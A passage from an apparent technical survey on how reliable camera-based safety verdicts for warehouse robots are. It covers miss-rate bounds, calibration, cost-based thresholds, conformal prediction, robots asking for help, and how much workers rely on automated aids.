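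Multiplying miss rates across repeated checks is easier to justify when each check has a new measurement error. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) does this for aircraft, treating every surveillance message as an independent chance to detect a conflict. The probability of never detecting the conflict falls from 0.319% with a look-ahead of 5 seconds to 0.025% with 7 seconds. Repeated checks may average out noise in position reports, but they do not correct a camera model's failure to recognise a crouching worker.

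Trackers can sometimes keep following a person whom the detector briefly misses, but they often fail. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven trackers on the same detections, recorded by a robot among pedestrians on a university campus. It measured how often each tracker kept the right person in the right place while the detector was missing them. After one second, the best tracker did so in 45.4% of cases, the second best in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. A version that received the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8%, so better tracking could help a good deal. However, all of these people had been detected for at least half a second beforehand, and a tracker cannot follow someone the detector has never found.

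Asking the same model again, or asking several models, has a similar limit. The evidence comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which language models answered written questions by estimating quantities from general knowledge, so it applies to robots only by analogy. Averaging one model's repeated answers to a question removes the random noise but not the error those answers share on that question. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme values.

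A majority vote helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. An engineer who wants a second check in the aisle would therefore do better to add a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, than a second model that uses camera images.

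### How many tests support a claim

Suppose an engineer stages n dangerous situations and the panel warns every time. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of n correct warnings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest miss rate that remains is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Under this rule, zero misses in 300 trials support a claim of "at most 1%". For smaller tests with no misses, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

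A miss during testing increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes a procedure for learned control programs that counts the failures in a series of test runs, calculates an exact upper limit on the failure rate and certifies the program only if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. By the same calculation, an engineer who sees one miss needs about 475 trials to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, and about 630 if she sees two. If she retrains the model to fix the miss, she should start counting again because the retrained model is a new one.

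Only dangerous situations count towards n. If one approach in 1,000 is dangerous and the robot has ten approaches an hour, the warehouse needs about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years of continuous operation, to collect 300 dangerous approaches. It could measure the false-alarm rate in a day. The limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. It would take three million failure-free hours to support that rate, so engineers estimate it from components instead.

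The trials must also be independent. The 1,419 unsafe frames from Farooq and colleagues come from only 86 events in at most 25 recordings. Even if a model caught every event, the data would only support a claim that it misses no more than 3.4% of events. If events in the same recording are so alike that only the recordings count as independent trials, that limit rises to about 11%. Farooq and colleagues made their main comparisons between recordings for this reason. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous running as other reasons why robot trials may not be independent.

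An accident log with no injuries is weaker evidence of safety than a test with no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harms, reviewers check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients and for how long. In a warehouse, a false "safe" verdict doesn't show up in the accident log if the worker happens to step aside. Six months without an injury can therefore include many false "safe" verdicts that go unnoticed unless someone reviews the video.

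The 3/n limit is an upper bound on the miss rate and a poor estimate of it. A panel with no misses in 50 trials has a limit of 5.8% and one with none in 300 has a limit of 1%, but the two may be equally good. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such limits, as the formula for injuries per hour would require, makes the result even more pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer to combine the test results with whatever else is known about the risk. That is reasonable for choosing between two panels, but the upper bound is safer for deciding whether people may rely on one, since the other information would often come from the supplier.

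### When the site differs from the test set

A new site usually has a different base rate. An engineer can correct for that by measuring the rate there and putting it into Bayes' rule, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical tests, points out that this stability is an assumption, which holds only if the presence of the disease is the only thing that affects the test result.

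For a camera in an aisle, sensitivity also depends on the mix of dangerous cases. Suppose a panel detects 98% of people who walk upright towards the robot and 60% of those who crouch. If 80% of the dangerous cases in the test set involve walking and the rest involve crouching, its sensitivity is 90.4%. At a site where workers are crouching at the bottom shelves in half of the dangerous cases, the same model's sensitivity is 79%. Specificity can also shift if the site has many coats on hooks or trolleys of roughly human height, which the panel may mistake for people.

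Engineers can correct for this by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of situation and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs at the site. In the example, the engineer can get the weights by counting walking and crouching approaches in a few days of video. But each kind needs its own trials, so it takes about 600 trials without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1% for both walkers and crouchers. Kinds of situation that nobody thought of still go untested.

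### Staged and simulated hazards

Real dangers are too rare to wait for, so engineers have to stage them. In the aisle, they could push a dummy on a trolley towards the moving arm, or have people approach while the drives are locked and the panel judges the movement the robot would have made. Three hundred such trials might take a week. The engineers should vary clothing, posture, lighting and direction, because 300 approaches by one person in one jacket are nearly the same trial repeated.

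A staged test can measure sensitivity but not the predictive values in ordinary operation. Half of the situations in the test may be dangerous, and at that base rate a warning from the panel with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right 95% of the time. Calculating the predictive values for ordinary operation also requires the base rate and the false-alarm rate found there.

Simulation is better suited to finding out how much harm an error would do. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) bypassed a simulated car's sensors and gave its driving software a list of the objects actually present. They then deleted objects from the list at random, varying how much of the time an object was missing and the average length of the gaps, up to 10 seconds. They argue that one long gap may matter more than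 the average detection rate. *PEM* (2023), a later paper on the same method, counts an error as critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour.

Such a simulation could show that the warehouse robot tolerates gaps of up to, say, 0.3 seconds. The engineer still has to measure in the aisle how often the real camera loses a worker for longer than that. Rendered images could supply some of those measurements, but only if the model misses the same people in rendered scenes as in real ones. She can check this by staging a sample of the rendered scenes with real people.

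Recordings and most simulations also leave out how people respond to the verdict. In a live aisle, a warning makes some workers step back, and others may move closer to the arm when the panel keeps showing "safe". The base rate measured before the panel was switched on may no longer hold once people act on its verdicts.

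## Calibrated confidence and the choice of threshold

A predictive value is an average over all verdicts of one kind, whether the score was close to the threshold or far from it. If the panel's software could attach a believable probability to each verdict, the worker could treat a doubtful "safe" differently from a clear one, and an engineer could work out the threshold from the costs of the two errors. A stated probability is believable in this sense if it is calibrated: of all the approaches that the software rates as 10% likely to be dangerous, 10% turn out to be dangerous. With C for the stated probability and Y equal to 1 if the danger is real, calibration means that

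P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every value of c.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software gives each of 10,000 approaches one of three probabilities of danger, and the safety engineer later learns from the recordings which approaches were dangerous.

| Stated probability of danger | Approaches | Dangerous in truth | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
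| 0.05% | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| 10% | 900 | 72 | 8% | 2 points |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the rows, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.685 percentage points, or about 0.007. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. A dangerous approach with a stated probability of 10% adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum, and a harmless one adds 0.01. The Brier score for the whole table is 0.0137. Lower is better for both.

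A useless model can have a perfect ECE. If the software gave every approach a probability of 1.77%, which is the overall share of dangerous ones, its ECE would be zero, but it could not tell one approach from another. Its Brier score would be 0.0174, worse than the panel's. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, explain the difference by splitting the Brier score in two:

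Brier score = E[(C − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)],

where η is the observed share of dangerous cases among those with the same stated probability. The first term measures calibration. The second is small when the model sorts cases into groups that are almost all dangerous or almost all harmless. For the table, the terms are 0.00015 and 0.0135.

The panel's top row is badly wrong, even though the panel looks excellent by either measure. The row contains 45 of the 177 dangerous approaches, about a quarter, and the software put the chance of danger there at 0.05% when it was really 0.5%, ten times higher. Correcting this would lower the Brier score by only about 0.1%, because differences between such small probabilities have little effect on squared error. Negative log-likelihood, which averages −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, is more sensitive and would fall by about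 9%. An engineer who cares about rare dangers should therefore look at the rows themselves, especially the one with the lowest stated probability.

### The threshold that follows from costs

Suppose the software gives an approach a probability p of danger. If the robot stops, the stop is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false stop). If the robot carries on, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Stopping is cheaper when

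p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false stop),

which rearranges to

p > C(false stop) / (C(false stop) + C(miss)).

A threshold of 50% is right only if a false stop is as bad as a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold should be 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That ratio is not excessive. If a false stop wastes 30 seconds, a miss is then treated as equivalent to a little over eight hours of lost work.

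In the top row of the table, the software gives a probability of danger of 0.05% instead of the correct 0.5%. This is below the threshold, so the robot carries on in all 9,000 cases and misses 45 dangers, which count as much as 45,000 false stops. It also makes 868 actual false stops in the other two rows. A robot that stopped at every approach would make 9,823 false stops and miss nothing, so the total for the panel with an ECE of 0.007 is more than four times the total for always stopping. With the correct figure of 0.5%, the rule would stop the robot in every row. At a cost ratio of 1,000, a model is better than always stopping only if it can identify approaches whose true probability of danger is below 0.1%.

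Verifying such a claim takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 approaches that each have a true 0.1% probability of being dangerous, about ten will be dangerous. If the engineer counts ten, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Her labels also have to be accurate, because a reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless approach in 1,000 as dangerous doubles the apparent rate.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a threshold on risk is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk, which it may not. When a fast arm is 5 cm from the worker's shoulder, the risk is at its highest, but braking no longer prevents contact. The robot should have stopped earlier, when the risk was lower.

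### How well control models predict their own success

Most measurements of calibration in robots concern whether the robot will complete its task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and each task was run from 50 random starting positions, for 500 attempts per model and suite. Counting compressed versions of one model, OpenVLA, the paper covered 22 combinations of model and suite.

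Zollo and Zemel used models that express a movement as a series of tokens, each with its own probability. Before the robot's first movement, they averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and used the average as the model's confidence in the whole task. A model can assign a high probability to its next movement and still fail later, so the study was partly a test of whether confidence in the first movement can stand in for confidence in the whole task.

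| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 |

The first and last rows show the best and worst ECE of the 22. On the suite called "10", a constant confidence of 50% would have had a better Brier score (0.25) than OpenVLA's stated confidence. UniVLA, by contrast, was mostly underconfident. It failed in fewer than 3% of its attempts, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 points of its average gap of 16, and the rest must be underconfidence. A robot that called for help whenever UniVLA's confidence was low would often do so when it didn't need any.

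The low ECE values need some caution. The researchers sorted each set of 500 attempts into 12 groups of about 42. With groups this small, a perfectly calibrated model with MolmoAct's success rate would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, unless the software corrects for this. Much of the measured 0.046 may therefore be noise. And 500 attempts are too few to test probabilities near 0.1%.

Zollo and Zemel tried two remedies that leave the robot's movements unchanged. In the first, a language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and the software averages the confidence over all versions. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. It did little for the other models, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly.

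The other remedy extends Platt scaling, a standard correction that replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β) and fits α and β to recorded outcomes. OpenVLA and MolmoAct control seven dimensions of movement, including wrist rotation and the gripper, and the ECE differed by a factor of up to two between dimensions. Fitting a separate α and β for each dimension lowered the ECE further than one overall correction, in some cases by almost 20%. Both remedies take little computation. But the correction has to be fitted to outcomes from the same tasks, and the study covers only simulated tasks for which the researchers had fine-tuned models.

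In the six combinations that Zollo and Zemel followed over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. They explain the decline by noting that the probabilities refer to the model's next movement, not to the success of the whole task. After the robot has knocked over a bottle, the task may be lost, but the model can still give its next movement a high probability.

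### Temporal-difference calibration

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues base an objection on this explanation. A robot that carries nothing can open or close its gripper without affecting the task. If the people who supplied the training data opened and closed it at random, the model will give each option a probability of 50%, even when success is certain. Confidence in single movements is therefore useful only after someone has calibrated it against the outcomes of whole attempts.

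For this they define a Brier score for each moment of an attempt. If f(h_t) is the predicted probability of success after the events h_t up to time t, and Y is the eventual outcome, then

BS(t) = E[(f(h_t) − Y)²].

The prediction that minimises this score is the true probability of success given everything that has happened so far. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs through rewards, call this probability the value function and have an established way to estimate it, temporal-difference learning. The software adjusts each prediction towards the next one, except the last, which it adjusts towards the actual outcome.

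Suppose a robot grasps a cup well at step 50 and drops it at step 90. The *SAFE* detector described earlier learns from this attempt that step 50 belonged to a failure. With temporal-difference learning, the target for step 50 is the prediction for step 51, which also reflects other attempts in which the robot held the cup well and succeeded. The predicted probability of success therefore stays high after the good grasp and falls when the robot drops the cup.

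Averaged over 21 random divisions of the tasks, the method's Brier scores were consistently lower over time than those of conventionally trained predictors, both in simulation and on recordings from a real robot arm. Using only the probabilities of the robot's movements, it matched or improved on *SAFE*, which needs the model's internal features. This is useful because suppliers of commercial models often withhold those features. However, like *SAFE*, it predicts whether the task will succeed, not whether people nearby are safe.

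*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) calibrates predictions of the chance that a camera-controlled system will stay safe over a coming period. It tests them on a simulated pole-balancing cart and two kinds of car. Before calibration, the predictors were typically overconfident, whether they predicted "safe" or "unsafe". Correcting them against recorded outcomes consistently reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), even for predictions further into the future. The paper concludes that a calibrated probability suits such uncertain systems better than a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

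### Interventions against efficiency

A safety gate is software that compares a score with a threshold and lets the robot act, or else slows it, stops it or calls a person. A stricter threshold prevents more accidents and interrupts more work. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025), on robots that people control through brain signals, writes this trade-off as a sum to maximise:

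α · Safety(τ) + β · (1 − Intervention(τ)) + γ · F1(τ),

where τ is the threshold, Intervention the share of trials in which the gate steps in, and F1 a measure of accuracy. The weights α and β do much the same work as the two costs in the formula above. However, this sum penalises a justified intervention as much as a needless one, so a gate can gain points by leaving real dangers alone. Counting only the needless interventions would avoid that.

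In the same study, the ECE was still between 0.156 and 0.287 after temperature scaling, a standard correction. The technique divides a model's raw scores by a constant before the software converts them into probabilities, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies it to collision risk and notes that it does not change the ranking of cases. Temperature scaling therefore cannot fix a model that tends to be more confident when it is wrong, a tendency Farooq and colleagues found in InternVL.

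Developers often choose the threshold by trial. *TRACE* (2026), on robots that follow a moving target, tried collision-risk thresholds from 0.50 to 0.90 and chose 0.868, near the point where the number of interventions changed most sharply. If the score were a calibrated probability, the cost formula would imply that a needless slowdown is more than six times as bad as a collision. This threshold makes sense only on an uncalibrated scale, so it cannot be reused with another model. In one of the paper's settings, a calibrated gate at first appeared to improve both success and collision rates, but the gain did not recur when the researchers repeated the evaluation.

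The choice of threshold may matter more than the method of measuring uncertainty. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared simple confidence scores with methods that need more computation because they run several models or several variants of one. On three benchmarks for recognising human activities, all the methods led to similar decisions about when to act, provided that the underlying model was competent. Below a certain level of competence, which differed between datasets, uncertainty predicted errors weakly and inconsistently. Changing the threshold affected the results much more than changing the method. The method also made little difference to a simulated robot's collision rate when the thresholds let the robot act equally often. None of the methods did much better than chance at detecting subtle novelty in the model's input, which is a serious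 gap if, for example, the training data included no workers carrying ladders.

Measuring risk and uncertainty separately can also help. A model may predict a 1% risk for an action whether its training data included many similar cases or none, but the prediction is less reliable if there were none. *SEVI* (2026), which presents a method for robots that learn by trial in the real world, compared gates that used the predicted risk, the uncertainty about that prediction, or both. The combined gate had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than the one based on risk alone and 31.1% fewer than the one based on uncertainty alone, and it also completed more tasks. These results come from the developers' tests of their own system on manipulation tasks such as inserting a USB plug.

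### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets engineers set a threshold with a known error rate, such as a miss rate of at most 5%, even if the scores are not calibrated. It requires only that higher scores tend to mean more danger.

1. Collect 99 unsafe situations that played no part in training the model.
2. Record the danger score that the model gives each one.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest.
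4. In operation, raise the alarm whenever the score is at or above this threshold.

This works because the next unsafe situation, if nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The panel misses it only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the original 99. It would then be in one of the first five places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, with n unsafe cases and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1).

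The lowest threshold of this kind is the lowest score, with k = 1. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 unsafe cases, so that n + 1 is at least 1,000. A single unsafe case that the model scored as harmless would then set the threshold, and the panel might sound the alarm at almost everything. The method limits misses but not false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the threshold from 99 cases would still keep misses to 5%, but about 95% of harmless situations would also trigger the alarm.

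### What the 5% guarantee averages over

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the engineer might have collected. She has only one set, and if its lowest scores happen to be high, her threshold is too high. For continuous scores, the true miss rate of a threshold set this way is usually between about 2% and 10%, with a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. To be at least 95% sure that her own panel misses no more than 5%, she has to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. The same assurance for the 0.1% bound requires about 3,000 cases instead of 999, which matches the 3/n rule.

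Like sensitivity, the guarantee is an average over different kinds of situation. If people walking make up 80% of the unsafe cases and people crouching make up the rest, a panel that misses 1% of the walking cases and 21% of the crouching cases misses 5% overall and still meets the guarantee. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of situation fixes this, but it requires a separate set of calibration cases for each kind and a sensor that can tell the kinds apart.

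The counting argument assumes that the new situation and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely, so any of them could equally well have come last. Ninety-nine frames from one recording do not meet this condition. Staged approaches meet it only if they are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

A change of site also breaks the assumption. If the new site had equal numbers of walkers and crouchers, the panel in the example would miss 11% of dangerous approaches. Derner (2026) also notes in *CATWAY* that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes. The 5% figure applies only to the old warehouse until the engineer has collected new unsafe cases at the new site.

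Changing the software has the same effect. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that stores each expert correction and consults it later. Every addition changes how the robot behaves, so they draw new calibration cases and set the threshold again after each round. Their method also tests every candidate threshold against the number of failures it produced and keeps only those that pass with high confidence, which addresses the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

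### Asking for help

The software can also withhold a verdict. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes an early example for robots, called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold so that the right step's probability is above it in a chosen share of cases. The robot carries out a step if it is the only one above the threshold, and asks for help if there are several. In one example, the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model gives the two options probabilities of 0.44 and 0.41. Both are above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

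The question clarifies what the person meant, but not whether the action is safe. If the person answers "the metal one", the hazard remains. *Introspective Planning* addresses this by giving the language model worked examples of reasoning, built from plans that people selected as both safe and in line with the request. The model retrieves similar examples before it decides. In three sets of tasks, this substantially improved both safety and compliance with the request.

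*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds a case in which a robot understands the request but cannot carry out any suitable movement. An answer in words would not help, so the robot asks a person to correct the movement itself. The method aims to include the right option in 85% of cases, and the researchers check that the robot asks often when an instruction is ambiguous and seldom when it is clear. That target may be adequate for choosing a cup, but it allows a miss rate of 15%, far above the rates that matter near people.

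Derner uses penalties to decide when a robot should ask. In his example, the penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and get the robot to carry it out. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, a robot that cannot ask should refuse once the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 4/(4 + 20), or 17%. A robot that can ask should execute below 5%, ask between 5% and 60%, and refuse above 60%. It therefore carries out fewer doubtful instructions and refuses fewer harmless ones.

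Such a rule needs graded probabilities. A common substitute is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the votes, but the votes are often unanimous, which gives every unanimous "clear" the same confidence. If that confidence is below the limit for acting, the robot never acts. This happened in two of the six model configurations that Derner tested. His method combines the vote with graded ratings of risk and ambiguity. On household instructions, its average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. By the calculation for tests without a failure, this result supports a miss rate of at most 2.1%. The tests used written descriptions, with no robot or camera.

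A robot that asks for help can take up a lot of a person's time. In a simulation where another trained model acted as the expert, Liu and colleagues measured how often their robot needed help. With the control model π0-FAST, the average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, and the expert took over at 49% of the decision points. Handing over the same number of decisions at random gave 65.5%, so the robot's requests were well timed. But a person who had to take over that often might save little time compared with operating the robot throughout.

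A request is easier to answer if it includes the reason. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) score how far the current situation is from anything in the robot's training examples. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's own position can indicate which of them is unfamiliar. If it is the camera image, a person could check the lens first. However, an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous, and a familiar aisle may be unsafe because someone is in it.

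A robot that keeps moving while it waits for an answer is in effect treating "cannot tell" as "safe". In early tests for *LEASH* (2026), which puts three safety gates around a robot's planner, a general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds for each check. A task needed at least ten checks, which adds up to more than three minutes of waiting, not counting any time spent asking a person. A worker at walking pace covers 32 metres in 20 seconds.

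The robot can stop instead, which is usually right for an arm that holds nothing, but wrong for a gripper that has closed on a sleeve and awkward for a robot that carries a hot pan or blocks an emergency exit. Engineers have to decide in advance, for each stage of a task, what the robot does while it waits for an answer and what it does if none comes. They also have to place the questions early enough that the robot can still reach a safe position. If the panel in the aisle shows "cannot tell" when the arm is already swinging, the worker has to judge the movement herself in less time than the software had.

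## Why people follow wrong verdicts and ignore right ones

A worker watching a robot arm can see for herself how fast it is moving and which way it is turning. The panel's verdict adds to that evidence, and she can reasonably give more weight to a good panel than a poor one. Even if she reasons well, she will therefore follow some wrong verdicts. We can't tell whether she relies on the panel too much until we work out how much its verdict should change her judgment.

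### How far a verdict should move the operator

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, reduces everything the worker sees to one quantity, the strength of her evidence for danger. Dangerous situations usually produce stronger evidence than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. She steps back whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called her criterion, which works like the panel's threshold. The index d′ is the distance between the average evidence in dangerous situations and in harmless ones, measured in standard deviations. (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but it is not the share of dangers detected.) With a d′ of 0, she can only guess. With a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages, she is right 84% of the time in both dangerous and harmless situations.

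*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, gives the best criterion as

c* = ln(β) / d′, with β = (1 − p) / p,

where p is the probability of danger once the verdict is known, and c* counts from the halfway point. A negative c* means that she should step back even on weak evidence. The formula treats both errors as equally bad. If they are not, β has to be multiplied by the cost of a needless step back and divided by the cost of a miss.

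Suppose the worker's d′ is 2, the panel has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 4% of situations are dangerous, which means 24 harmless situations for every dangerous one. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a needless step back, the two ratios cancel, and her best criterion without the panel is 0. A warning multiplies the odds of danger by 19, so it should lower her criterion by ln(19)/2, or 1.47. A "safe" verdict should raise it by the same amount.

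| What the panel shows | Best criterion | She steps back from a dangerous situation | She steps back from a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| "Unsafe" | −1.47 | 99% | 68% |
| "Safe" | +1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |

The worker and the panel together miss 4% of dangers, compared with 5% for the panel alone and 16% for the worker alone. Yet this ideal worker keeps walking after 68% of the panel's false "safe" verdicts. An investigator who looked only at those cases would probably conclude that she trusted the panel blindly.

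If a miss is instead 1,000 times as bad as a needless step back, all three criteria fall by about 1.9. She then steps back after 92% of the false "safe" verdicts, but also in 27% of the harmless situations that the panel correctly labels "safe". The gap between her two criteria stays the same because it depends only on the panel's accuracy and her d′.

The benchmark formula assumes that the operator's errors and the panel's are unrelated. If a stack of cartons hides the arm from both the operator and the camera, a "safe" verdict deserves less weight than the formula gives it.

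### Compliance and reliance, omission and commission

A worker can respond well to warnings and badly to all-clears, or the reverse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) therefore measures two shifts in people's threshold for deciding that something is wrong. Compliance is how far they lower it after a warning, and reliance is how far they raise it after an all-clear.

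False alarms should mainly reduce the shift after a warning (compliance), and misses should mainly reduce the shift after a "safe" verdict (reliance). If a panel detects 99% of dangers but also warns in 30% of harmless situations, a worker with a d′ of 2 should shift by only 0.6 after a warning but by 2.1 after a "safe" verdict. If the panel instead detects 70% of dangers and warns in 1% of harmless situations, the same worker should shift by 2.1 after a warning and 0.6 after a "safe" verdict.

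People may not keep compliance and reliance fully separate. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, participants who trusted their aid more after training later relied on it more (a correlation of 0.31), but trust did not predict compliance. If false alarms lower trust in the system as a whole, they could also make people doubt its "safe" verdicts, even when those are nearly always right.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automation bias means using automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to an error of omission when people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the panel stays dark while the robot arm swings and the worker does not look up. It leads to an error of commission when people follow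 a wrong instruction, as when the panel tells the worker to step left and she steps into the arm's path.

A false "safe" verdict can cause an error of omission or one of commission, depending on what the panel displays. If the panel lights up only for danger, it stays dark and the worker fails to act. If it shows a green "go" for safe, she may walk into the aisle because of that signal. Counts of omissions and commissions from one kind of panel therefore do not apply to the other.

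### Too little use of a good aid

Laboratory studies that apply the benchmark mostly find that people underuse good aids. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), 113 people across three experiments judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because the real split was about 52 to 48. In half of the test trials, an automated aid answered first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every trial they learned whether their own answer had been right.

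| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 84% |
| Participants with the aid | 90% |
| The aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 95% |

The first three figures come from the experiments, and the last follows from the formula for a person with a d′ of 2. The aid helped, but participants would have done better by copying it every time. A person who used the aid ideally would have overruled it in only about 4% of trials and followed most of its wrong answers.

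The participants moved their criteria in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. That estimate is rough, because the aid was wrong in only about seven of each person's 100 aided trials, and those trials strongly affect the calculated criterion. The accuracy figures are more reliable, and they hardly changed when the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence or when participants earned points for right answers.

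The participants' strategy is less clear. Their overall performance was close to what they would have achieved by probability matching, which here means settling each disagreement at random, with a 93% chance of siding with the aid. But probability matching would have shifted their criteria much more than Bartlett and McCarley measured. None of the seven strategies the two researchers considered was a close fit for both the overall performance and the criterion shifts.

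Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) describe the pattern in earlier research as a "sluggish" shift. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficient use of aids seen with coloured dots, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found it when people compared faces.

People lose the most potential benefit from an aid when it could help them most. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 participants tasks of varying difficulty and aids of varying reliability. Participants fell furthest short of ideal performance both when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

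### How reliable an aid has to be

An aid can make mistakes and still help. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon for this point. How much the aid can help also depends on the person using it. The next table shows the formula's results for someone who is right 84% of the time without the aid and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's.

| The aid is right | Best shift of criterion | Best possible accuracy together |
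|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.20 | 84.6% |
| 85% | 0.87 | 90.7% |
| 96% | 1.59 | 96.7% |

This person can gain at most about half a percentage point from the 60% aid, and would lose more than that by trusting it even slightly too much. Any aid that does better than chance adds something in theory, but an aid of this quality is not worth the attention it takes up.

Experiments with aids of these three reliabilities fit the calculation. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, people did better with an 85% or 96% reliable aid than with a 60% reliable one. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) reports that people's performance was near ideal when the aid was close to chance, but fell well short of ideal as the aid improved. According to the thesis, people look efficient with a poor aid because the best strategy is then to ignore it.

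Wiczorek and Meyer gave people an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Eighty students looked for faulty items among simulated products, each shown as a picture of bars. Half of the products were faulty. The students first worked alone. Then half of them received an aid whose red and green cues were right 90% of the time, and the other half received one whose cues were right 70% of the time. In each group, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

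| d′ | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| The aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Students alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
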